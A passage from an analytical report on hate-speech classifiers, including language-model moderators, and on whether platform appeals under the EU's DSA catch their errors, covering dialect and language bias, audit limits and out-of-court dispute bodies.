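Perspective correctly flagged nearly all plainly hateful sentences, but it also flagged nearly all sentences that rejected hatred. It behaved as if its rule were to flag hostile words near the name of a group, which works on ordinary hate speech but fails on sentences that condemn it. This is the pattern one would expect from misgeneralization.

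The same study provides evidence that training data can cause such failures. The researchers trained two copies of the language model BERT on different sets of tweets. One copy correctly accepted 17 of the 19 test sentences in which Black speakers reclaim the n-word, and the other accepted none. The sample is small, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. Since the two copies had the same design, the difference almost certainly came from the tweets.

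Another commercial tool, SiftNinja, made the opposite kind of mistake, accepting 87 per cent of the harmless cases but catching only 9 per cent of the hateful ones. A platform that used SiftNinja would probably receive fewer justified appeals than one that used Perspective, and its appeals record would look better even though it left up most of the hate speech.

### Bias against African American English

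Dialect is harder to test because researchers cannot simply swap one word. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a classifier on each of five collections of labelled tweets. They ran the classifiers on tweets by people whose vocabulary a statistical model associated with either Black or white Americans. One classifier labelled 17.3 per cent of tweets from the Black-associated group as offensive, compared with 6.5 per cent from the white-associated group. The other classifiers mostly showed gaps in the same direction.

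Nobody had labelled those tweets, so part of the gap could reflect real differences in how often people swear. When the researchers compared only tweets containing the same keyword, the gap usually shrank but did not disappear.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested their classifier on labelled tweets. It wrongly classified 46.3 per cent of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English. Its overall accuracy was 91 per cent, and it was more accurate on African American English than on white-aligned English because most of the African American English tweets in the test were labelled offensive. Comparing accuracy by dialect would therefore have hidden the difference in false positives.

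The labels may also be biased. In a separate experiment, Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether tweets could offend anyone. Without information about dialect, 42.5 per cent of the answers for tweets in African American English were yes. This fell to 33.1 per cent when the researchers told workers the dialect, and to 30.1 per cent when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. An appeal reviewer who does not recognise the dialect could easily repeat the classifier's mistake.

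### Commercial moderation services

Smaller platforms often buy moderation software instead of building it. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services between March and August 2024, using four English datasets and about five million queries. The next table covers two of the datasets. Civil Comments contains fairly long online comments, and most of the hateful ones are explicit, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus focuses on implied stereotypes.

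| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed | Implied hate: harmless flagged | Implied hate: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

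Perspective did well on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw itself published, but missed more than half of the hateful posts in the other dataset. Jigsaw developed Perspective on comments similar to those in Civil Comments, so it would be expected to do better on them. Jigsaw's own reported results matched Perspective's performance on Civil Comments but gave little indication of how much it would miss in the other dataset.

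To find out what triggered the mistakes, the researchers changed only the group named in a sentence, from a majority to a minority. The word "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 test sentences about Jewish people, including at least 185 of the 200 that were harmless.

The researchers also examined 928 wrongly flagged sentences by hand. At Microsoft, 27 per cent were neutral statements that the service seemed to have flagged only because they named a group. At Perspective, that share was 6 per cent, and slurs were a more common cause. Implied hate was a leading cause of missed sentences for all five services. Some speakers also avoided detection by using an unfamiliar term for the group they were attacking.

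A classifier that relies on group names therefore makes both kinds of mistake, flagging harmless posts that contain those names and missing hateful posts that do not. Successful appeals against removals would push the platform to be more lenient but would not help it recognise implied hate.

### Language models as moderators

Jigsaw is retiring Perspective, and platforms are turning to language models. These models can follow a written policy, so they might depend less on keywords.

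In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and dedicated moderation models from OpenAI and Mistral. They generated more than 1.3 million sentences by combining 125 groups with hateful, neutral and positive phrases. The systems often disagreed about the same text. For hateful sentences about "woke people", average scores ranged from 0.42 for OpenAI's moderation model to 0.94 for Mistral's.

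Most of the systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average hate score below 0.02, but Perspective and Mistral's moderation model averaged around 0.1. Mistral's model gave positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan scores above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03. Mistral's high scores suggest that its model was reacting to the group's name, though the difference could also reflect different policies, since some platforms ban praise of hate groups.

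Slurs produced a similar split. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.86 and 1.00 to otherwise positive sentences containing racial slurs against Black people, while OpenAI's moderation model gave them 0.02 to 0.14. A user could lose a post on one platform and keep it on another because the platforms use different suppliers' models. Comparing the platforms' overturn rates would not reveal that cause.

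*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) studied slurs in real and constructed posts. The sample contained 300 posts, each with one of three slurs, which target Black people, gay people and women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The researchers ran the posts through four general language models, four moderation models and Perspective.

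The systems' agreement with the community was close to chance, with Cohen's kappa between −0.10 and 0.30 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They did worst on the slur against Black people, where nearly every score was below zero. About 59 per cent of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have beaten nearly every system. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged all of the reclaimed uses, although its developers built it mainly to check chatbot conversations, not social media posts.

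Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions. This improved GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation model, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. ShieldGemma improved mainly because it became more lenient. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the change would let more real abuse through. Two of the moderation models, WildGuard and LlamaGuard 3, could not accept the definitions. A platform that learned about the problem from successful appeals would have to retrain or replace these two models.

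In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that models' decisions sometimes flipped when the text indicated the speaker's ethnicity, and that larger models were more robust. An earlier version (2024) describes tests on four models, with ethnicity either stated explicitly or implied by markers such as dialect. A changed decision may be correct for a reclaimed slur, but it is an error when the sentence's meaning does not depend on who is speaking.

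None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which may do considerably better. But the studies do show that replacing a keyword-driven classifier with a language model does not by itself solve the problem.

### How much hate speech stays up

Hateful posts are rare on a real platform but common in the datasets used by the studies above. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) started from all 375 million public tweets posted on 21 September 2022, before Elon Musk bought Twitter. Trained native speakers labelled a sample of 540,000 in eight languages. On average, 0.29 per cent were hateful under Twitter's own policy, equivalent to roughly 225,000 original tweets that day.

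Five months later, about 80 per cent of the hateful tweets were still online. The other 20 per cent overstates how many Twitter removed, because users also delete their own tweets. After accounting for other differences between tweets, the researchers found that hateful tweets were at most 2.8 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral ones, compared with 29 points for scams. Violent hate speech was no more likely to disappear than other hate speech.

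The researchers then tested whether software could have identified the hate speech on its own. Perspective could not achieve both high precision and high recall at any threshold in any of the eight languages. GPT-5.1, which they tested without giving it examples, had high recall only when its precision was very low. Many of the wrongly flagged tweets were rude but did not attack a protected group, and others quoted hate speech without endorsing it.

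Much of this happens because hate speech is rare. Suppose a classifier had Perspective's error rates on Civil Comments, flagging 3.3 per cent of harmless posts and catching 79 per cent of hateful ones. If 290 of 100,000 tweets were hateful, it would catch about 229 of them and wrongly flag about 3,290 harmless tweets. Its precision would be under 7 per cent.

The software was much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were in the 3.2 per cent with the highest scores, so reviewers who started at the top would find many of them quickly. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that so much hate speech remained more because of the shortage of reviewers than because of the technology.

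### Smaller languages and dialects

The software performed particularly poorly on non-European languages. In a simulation by Tonneau and colleagues, about 1,000 moderators working with the software could prevent much of the exposure to hateful tweets in German. Achieving a similar reduction in Arabic would take at least ten times as many moderators, partly because there were more tweets and the software ranked them less well.

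For many languages, researchers first have to build a suitable test, because a translation of the English tests can miss differences between languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the functional tests to ten languages, including Arabic and Mandarin. It leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent, and it adapts the spelling tests to other scripts.

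Poor training labels are another problem. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), a post on EFF's Deeplinks blog, cites research by the Center for Democracy and Technology which found that datasets in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili contain inconsistent and inaccurate labels, partly because companies hire few annotators who speak these languages. If a platform also has few appeal reviewers who speak them, the same gap in knowledge affects both the classifier and the appeals process.

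### Over-removal of Arabic content

According to Deeplinks, documents leaked by the former Meta employee Frances Haugen showed that the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77 per cent of the time. This probably means that 77 of every 100 Arabic posts the algorithms removed were nonviolent, a precision of 23 per cent. It cannot plausibly mean that the algorithms deleted 77 per cent of all nonviolent Arabic posts, since little Arabic content would then have remained on Facebook.

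On that reading, the error rate was far higher than the roughly 10 per cent that Meta later estimated for all its removals worldwide. The two figures cover different years and policies, so they do not show that Arabic moderation improved. The accuracy figures that platforms report by language in the EU do not cover Arabic, which is not an official EU language.

The consultancy BSR, which Meta commissioned to review its moderation in Israel and Palestine during the violence of May 2021, reported in 2022 that Meta had removed too much Arabic content and too little Hebrew content. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. BSR also thought that the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, which was less common in the training data.

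Human review may have made this worse. Meta did not always send Arabic posts to reviewers who understood the dialect, and reviewers' decisions became training data. A reviewer's misunderstanding could train the classifier to make the same mistake.

### Decline over time

Language changes after a classifier's training ends. In Britain, "gammon" meant ham before it also became a political insult. *HALTT* (2026) summarises earlier research that consistently found hate speech classifiers performed much worse on posts written long before or after their training data.

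*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.76 on hateful posts from 2017 to 0.60 on those from 2022. Most other models also got worse at detecting hate in later posts.

Most of this apparently steep decline came from a change in the mix of posts. Judging from the published scores, about half of the 2017 posts were hateful, compared with about 29 per cent in 2022. When hateful posts are rarer, precision falls, and F1 falls with it, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. For GPT-4o, that effect alone would have lowered F1 to about 0.63. The model caught about 80 per cent of hateful posts in both years, but its false positive rate rose from about 30 to 36 per cent.

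The study's other experiment avoids this problem by comparing sentences that have the same meaning and differ by only one word, so a different verdict is an error whatever the share of hateful posts. The researchers used 341 pairs, in which one sentence contained a recent coinage such as "doomscrolling". Six of the 20 models classified the two sentences differently in more than 10 per cent of the pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9.4 per cent and Perspective in 2.9 per cent.

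A decline can also affect one kind of content while the average looks stable. In an experiment on Civil Comments, *DriftGuard* (2026) compared a monitor for changes across all posts with one for attacks on identity groups. Only the narrower monitor raised an alarm.

### Which failures leave a trace in appeals

The next table matches each failure with the evidence it would probably leave in published appeals data.

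| Failure | Likely trace | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Removing counter-speech or negated hate | Visible in individual cases | A fluent reviewer can easily recognise the mistake |
| Removing neutral mentions of a group | Diluted in an average | Published complaint data do not separate topics |
| Removing posts in a dialect that reviewers understand | Diluted in an average | Published complaint data do not separate dialects |
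| Removing posts in a dialect that reviewers misread | Absent | Reviewers reject the valid appeals |
| Removing reclaimed slurs | Visible or absent | It depends on whether the reviewer knows or believes who is speaking |
| Gradual decline as language changes | Diluted in an average | Changes in policy and appeal behaviour can hide a slow rise in reversals |
| Missing implied hate, new terms or altered spellings | Absent from appeals against removals | The author has no reason to complain |

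Even visible failures enter the appeals record only if the author appeals, and when reviewers make the same errors as the classifier, the record can be misleading as well as incomplete. Suppose people post 10,000 harmless tweets in African American English and 10,000 in white-aligned English, and a platform removes them at the rates that Sap and colleagues measured. It wrongly removes 4,630 in the first group and 900 in the second. If one in ten of the affected authors appeals, there are 463 appeals from the first group and 90 from the second. If reviewers then recognise 30 per cent of the mistakes in the first group and 90 per cent in the second, they restore about 139 and 81 posts respectively.

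The fivefold difference in wrongful removals shrinks to less than twofold in reversals. The overturn rates are even more misleading, at 30 per cent for African American English and 90 per cent for white-aligned English. An analyst who treated a high overturn rate as a sign of poor moderation would conclude that the platform served speakers of African American English better.

Automated appeals can have the same effect, as in the case of the Gaza video, where Meta's software made both decisions.

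Missed violations appear in appeals data only if someone reports the post and then contests the platform's decision not to remove it. The Oversight Board describes a Facebook post in Polish that showed a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with a caption about curtains that hang themselves. Meta's systems failed to identify it as encouraging suicide, and the Board overturned the decision to leave it up. By contrast, Tonneau and colleagues studied a single day of tweets and found that roughly 180,000 hateful ones were still online five months later.

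### Limits of the audits

Hartmann and colleagues tested services that anyone can buy, and these may differ greatly from the systems that Facebook or TikTok runs internally. A platform can also consider the account's history, the image attached to a post and reports from other users. It can choose a different threshold, or send a high-scoring post to a reviewer instead of deleting it. A 58 per cent false positive rate in a test therefore does not mean that a platform using the same service would delete 58 per cent of harmless posts.

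Artificial test items make the causes of mistakes easier to identify, but they are a poor guide to how often mistakes occur. HateCheck's cases average nine words and have no surrounding conversation. Fasching and Lelkes built all their sentences from templates, which leave out most sarcasm, slang and coded references. Röttger and colleagues also warn that a good result shows only that a classifier lacks one specific weakness. A company could train its software on sentences like those in the test and pass without fixing the underlying problem.

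The correct label is sometimes a matter of opinion. When Hartmann and colleagues reread sentences that the services had supposedly flagged by mistake, they judged 13 per cent of Perspective's and 10 per cent of OpenAI's to be hateful after all. They also doubted that 7 to 12 per cent of the supposed misses were hateful. Their two coders agreed only moderately on what caused the errors. The annotators who labelled the posts that Chance and Chang used had to assume that each author belonged to the group the slur targets, which a platform often cannot know.

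These problems affect the exact error rates more than comparisons that change only one word. If swapping one group's name for another raises a neutral sentence's hate score, uncertain labels cannot explain the increase. Researchers need access to a platform's own classifier to find out whether it does the same. The DSA gives approved researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that this right does not cover outside moderation services such as Perspective.

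## Who appeals and who does not

A wrongful removal appears in the appeals record only if the user notices it, finds out how to contest it and decides that an appeal is worth the effort. Surveys, platform reports and a field experiment give some idea of how many people drop out at these steps, but no study has followed the same users through all of them.

### Learning about the removal and the right to appeal

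According to Traficom's *Are you aware of your rights online?*, a survey the Finnish regulator commissioned in late 2025, only 44 per cent of people whose content a platform had removed or restricted received a justification. Some of the others may have missed or forgotten a notice. But the survey could also understate the problem, because people who never discovered that a platform had demoted their posts could not report it.

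A vague notice can be almost as bad as none. GFF, a German civil rights organisation, argues in a DSA complaint that users often cannot tell why a platform suspended an account or removed a post, so they have little chance of contesting a mistake. Giving a reason doesn't always solve this. Atreja et al. piloted a new appeal form with banned users on Reddit, where volunteers can ban people from the communities they run. Of the 34 who completed it, 11 said they didn't know why they had been banned, although the moderators' message had given a reason.

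Only 28 per cent of Finnish consumers knew their rights when a platform removes content or when they report something illegal. CEDMO, a Central European research network on digital media, surveyed nine countries with the polling company Ipsos and found that about one person in five had heard of the DSA. Not knowing the law is probably a smaller obstacle to a first appeal than a missing notice, since anyone can press an appeal button without knowing which law requires it.

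Signposting matters more for the out-of-court bodies, which users may never hear of unless the platform mentions them. In May 2025, a network of these bodies complained of low visibility and limited uptake and asked regulators to publicise users' rights (Tar, 2025, *EU dispute resolution bodies press regulators to raise awareness of users' rights*). Appeals Centre Europe believes that awareness depends partly on how prominently each platform directs users to such bodies. Facebook and Instagram together received about as many internal complaints as TikTok in the second half of 2025, but between April 2025 and March 2026 the Centre received almost six times as many eligible disputes about them as about TikTok. Better signposting and campaign groups' choice of targets could each explain part of that gap.

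Some users want to contest a removal they know about but have no suitable route. Facebook, for example, largely stopped offering appeals in spring 2020. More recently, individual users sent Appeals Centre Europe over 14,000 requests to review account suspensions, but only a little over 5,000 were within its scope and contained enough information to process. The Centre's forms are available in only seven languages, so Hungarian and Romanian speakers have to make their case in a second language. None of the forms is in Lithuanian, Greek or Slovak, yet Lithuania, Cyprus and Slovakia were among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per head.

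### Deciding whether an appeal is worth the effort

People have less reason to appeal when they have little to lose. Trujillo and colleagues found that for Pinterest's entries in the EU database, the median time from a post's creation to the decision to restrict it was 372 days. Many users will have forgotten the post by then.

Real people are probably more likely to contest the loss of an account than the removal of content. At Appeals Centre Europe, 44 per cent of eligible disputes came from people who wanted an account back and 16 per cent from people who wanted their content back. Those shares alone do not show that users are more likely to contest bans, because most of Meta's entries in the EU database also concern accounts. However, many of the accounts that Meta disables are fake, and their owners are unlikely to approach a dispute body.

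Others expect to lose or get no answer. In 2018 research that Atreja et al. cite, users described appealing as "speaking into a void". In the Reddit community that Atreja et al. studied, moderators never replied to 40 per cent of appeals under the usual process.

The largest measured drop in appeals comes after a platform rejects a complaint. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that the largest platforms and search engines received 14,989 out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025. That is about one for every 1,800 internal complaints that platforms had rejected. Users won 85.5 per cent of the disputes that reached a decision, but default decisions probably inflate that figure, and a win may not change the platform's decision. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) lists 12 rulings against YouTube in the first half of 2025, none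 of which the company implemented. The median YouTube dispute took 151 days. A user who knew this could reasonably give up even with a strong case.

EFF argues that YouTube creators avoid copyright disputes because they might lose their channels. This is plausible, but there is no good estimate of how many wronged users don't contest decisions because they fear a penalty.

### A longer appeal form on Reddit

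A platform can discourage hopeless appeals by making people do more work before anyone reads them. Atreja et al. tested this in their four-month AppealMod experiment in 2022 on r/pics, a picture-sharing community with over 29 million members. They randomly assigned 438 people who appealed against permanent bans to a control group, which messaged the moderators as usual, and 442 to a group that first had to complete the AppealMod form.

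The form asked users to describe the rule that led to their ban, explain their behaviour and say how they might act differently in future. It also showed them five comments and asked which ones the community should allow. A bot hid each appeal from the moderators until the user had finished the form, which took a median of just under five minutes.

| | Usual process | AppealMod |
|---|---|---|
| People who appealed | 438 | 442 |
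| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Toxic share of the appeals they saw | 13.2% | 3.8% |
| Share of those appeals that got a reply | 60% | 80% |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

The form reduced the moderators' workload and discouraged abusive users more than others. Of the people whose first message was toxic, as measured by Perspective, 8.7 per cent completed the form, compared with 32.7 per cent of everyone else. Even so, about 259 of the 311 people who abandoned their appeals had sent a first message that was not toxic.

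Many of those 259 may have had weak cases. Atreja et al. trained a model on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict from a user's first message whether moderators would grant the appeal, and used it to establish that users with more promising appeals were more likely to finish the form. If both groups contained the same share of winning cases, AppealMod users would have won about 48 appeals under the usual process. They won 42, which suggests that nearly nine in ten people with winning cases persisted.

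That estimate is probably too high. Moderators said the form gave them useful context, so some of the 42 may have won only because of what they wrote in it. Those wins would hide the loss of others who gave up. The experiment was also too small to show whether the form reduces or increases successful appeals. Its results are compatible with a cut of about 40 per cent or a rise of nearly 30 per cent.

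The result is also hard to apply to wrongful removals, because a granted appeal on r/pics did not necessarily mean that the ban was a mistake. Moderators favoured people who apologised and seemed unlikely to break the rules again. Users banned by mistake had nothing to apologise for, yet the form still included a question about how they might behave differently. An innocent user could easily find this insulting and leave, while a guilty user who wanted to return had good reason to answer thoughtfully.

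So the experiment is good evidence that friction screens out abusive appeals and appeals that moderators would have rejected anyway, but weak evidence that it does not deter wronged users. The effect could also vary by language, because the form was in English and Atreja et al. warn that people with another first language may have found it harder to complete. They collected no demographic data that could test this. They also expect that more people would finish such a form on Facebook, because people banned from a Facebook group can no longer see it, while people banned from r/pics can still look at the pictures.

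### Penalties for unfounded complaints

The DSA lets platforms stop processing complaints from people who repeatedly submit "manifestly unfounded" ones. The largest platforms reported 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, 1.52 million of them by YouTube, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. They reported only 438 suspensions for unfounded reports about other people's content.

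YouTube's figure of 1.5 million probably counts suspended appeals, not people barred from appealing. In its report on the first half of 2025, Google wrote that YouTube does not restrict users' ability to submit complaints, but it listed 114,362 suspended appeals about advertisements on YouTube. If YouTube reported the same way six months later, the 1.5 million are also advertising appeals, and one advertiser could have filed many of them.

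A large number of such appeals would help explain a strange change in YouTube's results. The next table combines user content and advertising. Its figures for the second half of the year are calculated from the blog's total and overturn rate.

| YouTube complaints in the EU | January to June 2025 | July to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 2.2 million | 7.0 million |
| Successful | 0.87 million | 0.67 million |
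| Unsuccessful | 1.3 million | 6.3 million |
| Overturn rate | 40% | 10% |

Successful complaints fell by less than a quarter, while unsuccessful ones rose almost fivefold. If the number of unsuccessful complaints had stayed the same, the overturn rate would have fallen only to about 34 per cent. Most of the drop in the overturn rate therefore comes from the rise in unsuccessful complaints, which could easily happen without any improvement in YouTube's classifiers. The switch to the common EU templates may also have changed how YouTube counts complaints.

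Google Shopping, by contrast, stopped 40,355 users from submitting complaints in the first half of 2025, yet 73 per cent of the complaints it decided in that period succeeded. Some of the suspended users were no doubt abusing the system. But a merchant whose listings a classifier keeps removing by mistake also has to complain repeatedly, and if reviewers make the same mistake as the classifier, those complaints will look unfounded. The suspension would then silence a user who could have provided repeated evidence of the same error. Google Maps and Google Play do not need this penalty because they don't allow repeat complaints.

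### Advertisers, sellers and campaign groups

People whose income depends on a decision appear to contest it more often. In the first half of 2025, Google received 1.72 million complaints about advertisements on YouTube and 490,000 about everything else on the service, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. In the second half, YouTube made 1.6 times as many own-initiative decisions about advertisements as about user content. If these ratios were similar in both periods, advertisers contested decisions roughly twice as often as other users.

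Money also matters in complaints about user content. Google explains that most of the 247,000 decisions YouTube reversed in that category concerned restrictions on payments to creators. It encourages creators who earn money from YouTube to appeal and says the process is quick and easy to access. Adding the 619,000 reversals on advertisements gives 867,000 in all, of which fewer than 124,000, or 14 per cent, concerned anything other than advertisements or payments. YouTube's overturn rate therefore mostly reflects commercial disputes, and it could stay level even if the software that removes ordinary users' videos became much worse.

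People who want an account or a listing back do not necessarily have a strong case. In the same half-year, Google reversed most of the Google Shopping decisions it reviewed, but only 7 per cent of those in a category made up largely of complaints about terminated Google accounts. Account holders may appeal even when their chances are poor because they have a lot to lose, whereas merchants can often fix their listings.

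Three campaign groups, digiQ, the 'NEVER AGAIN' Association and the Belgium-based Media Diversity Institute Global, each submitted a large batch of disputes about hateful posts that platforms had left up, Courthouse News reports. Appeals Centre Europe received nearly 1,600 eligible disputes in March 2026, nine times as many as in April 2025. The Centre attributes that record month to user groups, although it had also begun to cover Instagram and account suspensions between those dates. Belgium and Slovakia, where two of the three groups are based, are among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per head. That ranking may reflect where campaigners work more than where moderation is worst.

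Without such groups, missed violations would hardly appear in the record. In the first half of 2025, only 1.2 per cent of the complaints YouTube received about user content were objections to it leaving something up. At Appeals Centre Europe, such cases made up 39 per cent of eligible disputes.

YouTube's share is low even though it receives many reports. It received about 742,000 legal notices in those six months, more than half of them about copyright, and took about 424,000 actions in response. If each action answered one notice, nearly 318,000 notices led to no action. YouTube received only 5,782 complaints about inaction on user content. Many of the rejected notices were probably unfounded, but someone who reports a hateful video also gains little personally from pursuing the matter, and even the first report can be difficult. HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) found that all the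 platforms it tested made their reporting channels hard for users to access. According to research cited by Trujillo and colleagues, platforms also often expect people without legal training to say what kind of illegal content they are reporting.

### Errors that appeals over-represent and under-represent

Appeals data over-represent errors that made users lose money or their accounts, because those users have the most reason to persist. They probably also over-represent obvious errors, since people are more willing to contest a decision they expect to overturn. At the out-of-court stage, they over-represent hate speech that platforms left up, because organised groups look for it and have staff to file the paperwork.

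Appeals under-represent small losses, such as the removal of a comment or an old post, or a demotion the user never noticed. Each does little harm, but together they could account for most of a classifier's mistakes, because software handles far more comments than paid partnerships. Missed violations are also under-represented in every internal complaint system for which the figures above give a breakdown, as are errors affecting people who received no explanation they could dispute.

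It is less clear which social groups are missing from appeals. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) cites research finding that political conservatives, transgender people and African Americans experience moderation more often than other users. They may therefore have more decisions to contest, but the finding does not show whether they contest a larger or smaller share. The same paper notes that users form their own theories of how moderation works, some of them false or exaggerated. A user who thinks a platform is biased against people like her might appeal every removal in protest, or might not appeal at all.

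The language gap is the most important one for studying misgeneralization. Slovak or Maghrebi Arabic speakers are more likely than English speakers to post content unlike a classifier's training data. They may also get a notice in an unfamiliar language, have to appeal in a second language, and have their appeal reviewed by someone who does not know their dialect. If these obstacles reduce appeals, there will be the least appeals data for the languages in which classifiers are most likely to misgeneralize. This inference is reasonable, but confirming it would require appeal rates by language.

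## Whether appeals work as oversight or mainly as a cost

Internal appeals correct millions of mistakes, and each correction costs little. But they are weak oversight because the company that made the original decision also judges whether it was wrong and whether to change anything. Outside bodies are more independent, but they hear few cases, and platforms often ignore the rulings of out-of-court dispute bodies.

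### Five tests of oversight

An appeals process works as oversight of a classifier if it meets five conditions: the reviewer is independent of the first decision, wronged users can reach the reviewer, the ruling comes in time to matter, the platform carries it out, and the findings lead to changes in the system that made the mistake. A process that meets only the first four could leave the classifier making the same mistakes.

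| Test | Internal appeal | Out-of-court body | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewer | No | Yes, but it relies on platforms to send the content | Yes, but Meta chooses which ban cases it hears |
| Within reach | For most users | For few users | For almost nobody |
| In time | Varies from minutes to weeks | Seldom | Seldom |
| Carried out | Yes | Often not | Yes, for individual posts |
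| Changes the system | Sometimes, but outsiders can rarely check | Little evidence so far | Sometimes |

An internal reviewer works from the same rules and training as the people and software that made the first decision. Agarwal and colleagues accept that such a reviewer is not independent. But the decision to complain comes from a user outside the company, so an internal appeal can bring up a case that nobody at the platform would have thought to look for.

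Out-of-court bodies have no stake in defending the platform, but they could have a financial reason to favour users. The platform pays the fees when the user wins, so a body that earned less when users lost would gain from ruling in their favour. Appeals Centre Europe sided with the platform in 41 per cent of the cases where it saw the content, so it does not rule for users automatically.

Some gaps in coverage come from the platforms' reading of the law. According to Appeals Centre Europe, YouTube maintains that the DSA doesn't cover comments, which would leave users whose comments are removed without an outside review. Outside Europe the options can be worse. Deeplinks writes that researchers who study Arabic-language moderation still see too many removals, while "paths to remedy have all but collapsed", though it gives no figures for the collapse.

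Speed matters most for posts about current events. The Centre takes between two weeks and three months to decide. The Czech photographer whose blurred nude Facebook had removed complained in December 2025 and got the picture back in March 2026. That delay is tolerable for a photographer, but a ruling that late would be useless for a post about an election.

Compliance is the out-of-court bodies' biggest weakness. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in cases from three campaign groups and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. In March 2026, the non-profit Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist Instagram posts and comments on a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. By the time it reported, the Centre had reviewed 20 and ruled against Meta in all of them, yet several of the posts were still online. Nobody can calculate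 a reliable compliance rate, because platforms do not consistently tell the Centre what they did. The DSA lists carrying out these rulings as one way large platforms can reduce systemic risks, but that is a much weaker incentive than a binding order.

The Centre also has little direct influence on classifiers, since it rules on single disputes and leaves general observations about policy out of its decisions. The Oversight Board has had more influence, as its cases led Meta to build a classifier for health content and to change its rule on the word "shaheed". But Meta never addressed the Board's proposal to keep checking a representative sample of automated removals, which would have done more to reveal errors the Board had not yet seen.

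### The case against post-by-post review

Some scholars think these weaknesses are inherent in reviewing one post at a time. In *Governing Online Speech*, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2021) argues that platforms handle so much speech that enforcing any rule is a matter of probability and always involves error. A platform can therefore choose only how many mistakes to make and of which kind.

*Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) argues that the important decisions in content moderation happen before anyone posts anything. Individual review doesn't change those decisions, so in Douek's view it produces "accountability theatre". Douek therefore disagrees with regulators and academics, who tend to picture a platform as a rough copy of a court system, in which moderators apply written rules to one post after another. That picture makes more due process, with better notices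 and more appeals, seem like the natural remedy for bad moderation. Douek instead wants lawmakers to regulate the design of the system, continuously and in advance.

Appeals can reverse wrongful removals without testing the policy that caused them. Suppose that during a war a platform lowers the score at which its software removes posts for incitement. The change catches 200,000 more posts that incite violence and wrongly removes 50,000 that do not. Users could appeal all 50,000 wrongful removals and win without any reviewer considering whether the change was a good one. The people protected by the other 200,000 removals would not be parties to any of the appeals. The lower threshold would also stay in place, so the software would keep removing harmless posts.

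### What appeals add

*Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, by the legal scholar Kate Klonick, replies to Douek's critique. Klonick points out that the supposedly outdated picture of moderation is only about five years old, and she rejects the choice between individual and systemic approaches as a false one. That seems right, since a woman who loses her business account isn't helped by learning that the classifier is 97 per cent precise, and regulating thresholds doesn't require a platform to stop hearing her appeal. Douek's argument is a much stronger case against relying on appeals as the main form of accountability than for having fewer of them.

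Appeals can reveal errors that random samples miss. Suppose a platform removes ten million posts, including 1,000 in a dialect with few speakers, and half of those 1,000 removals are wrongful. An audit of 3,500 randomly chosen removals has about a 70 per cent chance of including no posts in the dialect. If users appeal 5 per cent of the wrongful removals in the dialect, the platform receives 25 valid complaints. An audit aimed at the dialect would be better than either, but someone has to suspect a problem before ordering one, and the 25 complaints could raise that suspicion. They can do so only if the platform records the dialect and the reviewers understand it. Agarwal and colleagues note that groups who appeal less get less protection from any check based on appeals.

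Another reply is that complaints give regulators evidence. Appeals Centre Europe passed examples from the three campaign groups' disputes to the European Commission and the board of national regulators for their report on systemic risks. Complaints from individual users also contributed to the Commission's case against Meta, described below, which ended in binding changes. Those changes concern how people report and appeal, but not how any classifier works.

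### Quality review at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals

The legal site Jotwell's review of an early version of Douek's 2022 article concludes that moderation has more to learn from administrative law than from judges. Government agencies that decide many cases have long checked their own work, and one accidentally created a randomised test of whether this helps.

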